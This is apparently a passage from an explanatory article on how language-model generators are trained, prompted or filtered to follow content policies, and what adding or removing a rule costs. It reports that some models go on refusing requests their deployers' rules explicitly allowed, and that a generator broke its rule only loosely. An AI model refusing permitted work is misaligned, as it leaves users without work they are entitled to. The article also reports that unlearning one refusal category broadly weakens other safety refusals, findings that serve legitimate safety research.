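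The training algorithm also affected safety. Jiang and colleagues tried reward distillation, in which the original generator writes 100 responses to each prompt and a copy learns to match the differences in reward between some of the best and some of the worst. With CSRM, this led to higher safety than REINFORCE++ under four of the five rule sets. For game development, safety reached 0.98, although helpfulness fell to 3.68. Reward distillation usually had the lower combined score, but a developer who cared mainly about the prohibition might still prefer it.

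These rules were new to the reward model, but each generator was trained and tested under the same rule set. The experiment shows that a developer can train for a new rule without first collecting labels for it, but not that a generator trained under one rule set would obey another. Sometimes it should not, since the publisher, for example, forbids violent detail that the game developer allows.

One published example also shows that a generator can follow its own rule only loosely. The publisher bans any reference to alcoholic drinks or to places that serve them. When asked for a story about teenagers having fun at a bar, the generator trained with Llama Guard wrote that they got tipsy. The one trained with CSRM wrote that they drank juices and mocktails. Jiang and colleagues considered this the best response, but it broke the rule by setting the story in a bar and comparing the drinks with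 "their alcoholic counterparts".

### Adding a rule and taking one away

Retraining the generator takes more computation than any other way of adding a rule. Kim and colleagues needed four graphics processors for five to ten hours to train a model with only 1.5 billion parameters. Jiang and colleagues' settings imply that each REINFORCE++ run generated and scored about 41,000 responses. *PolicyAlign* (2026) describes a way to avoid collecting examples by using a copy of the model that is given the written policy to train one that is not. The developer must still retrain the model whenever the policy changes. If customers want different combinations of rules, the number of models doubles with each optional rule, so eight optional rules could require 256 models.

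Once the generator has learned to follow run-time instructions, a developer can edit them in a few minutes, but the generator has to process the rules with every request. In Pathmanathan and Huang's comparison, putting the rules in the prompt raised the average number of tokens per request from 633 to 2,082. A developer can change a filter without changing the generator, using a new classifier or new text for a policy-conditioned one, but every request requires computation for the classifier and any repeated sampling.

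A rule is hardest to remove when it is in the model's weights. In *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment*, Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2025) retrained chatbots to stop refusing one category of request, and other refusals weakened as well. When they targeted a broad category called "safety" in a Mistral model, its refusal rate fell from 67% to 10% for cybersecurity requests and from 96.5% to 39.5% for prompts about bias. Including examples of the refusals they wanted to keep restored the cybersecurity rate but raised the bias rate only to 56.5%. Targeting cybersecurity instead of safety weakened other refusals less. A developer who has kept a copy of the generator from before it was trained on the unwanted rule would do better to start again from that copy.

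Deleting a run-time instruction stops a refusal only if the instruction caused it. Pathmanathan and Huang switched off their rule about violence, but the model remained almost as safe on violent requests because it had already learned to refuse them in its original training. The untrained Llama model in Zhang and colleagues' study likewise refused to discuss why a criminal's victims might all be male students of color, although the prosecutor's rules explicitly allowed this.

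A filter is the easiest method to reverse, as long as the generator can still write the newly permitted text. Redwood only filtered its generator's output, so if it had decided to allow injuries to vampires, they could have appeared at the generator's original rate as soon as the filter changed.
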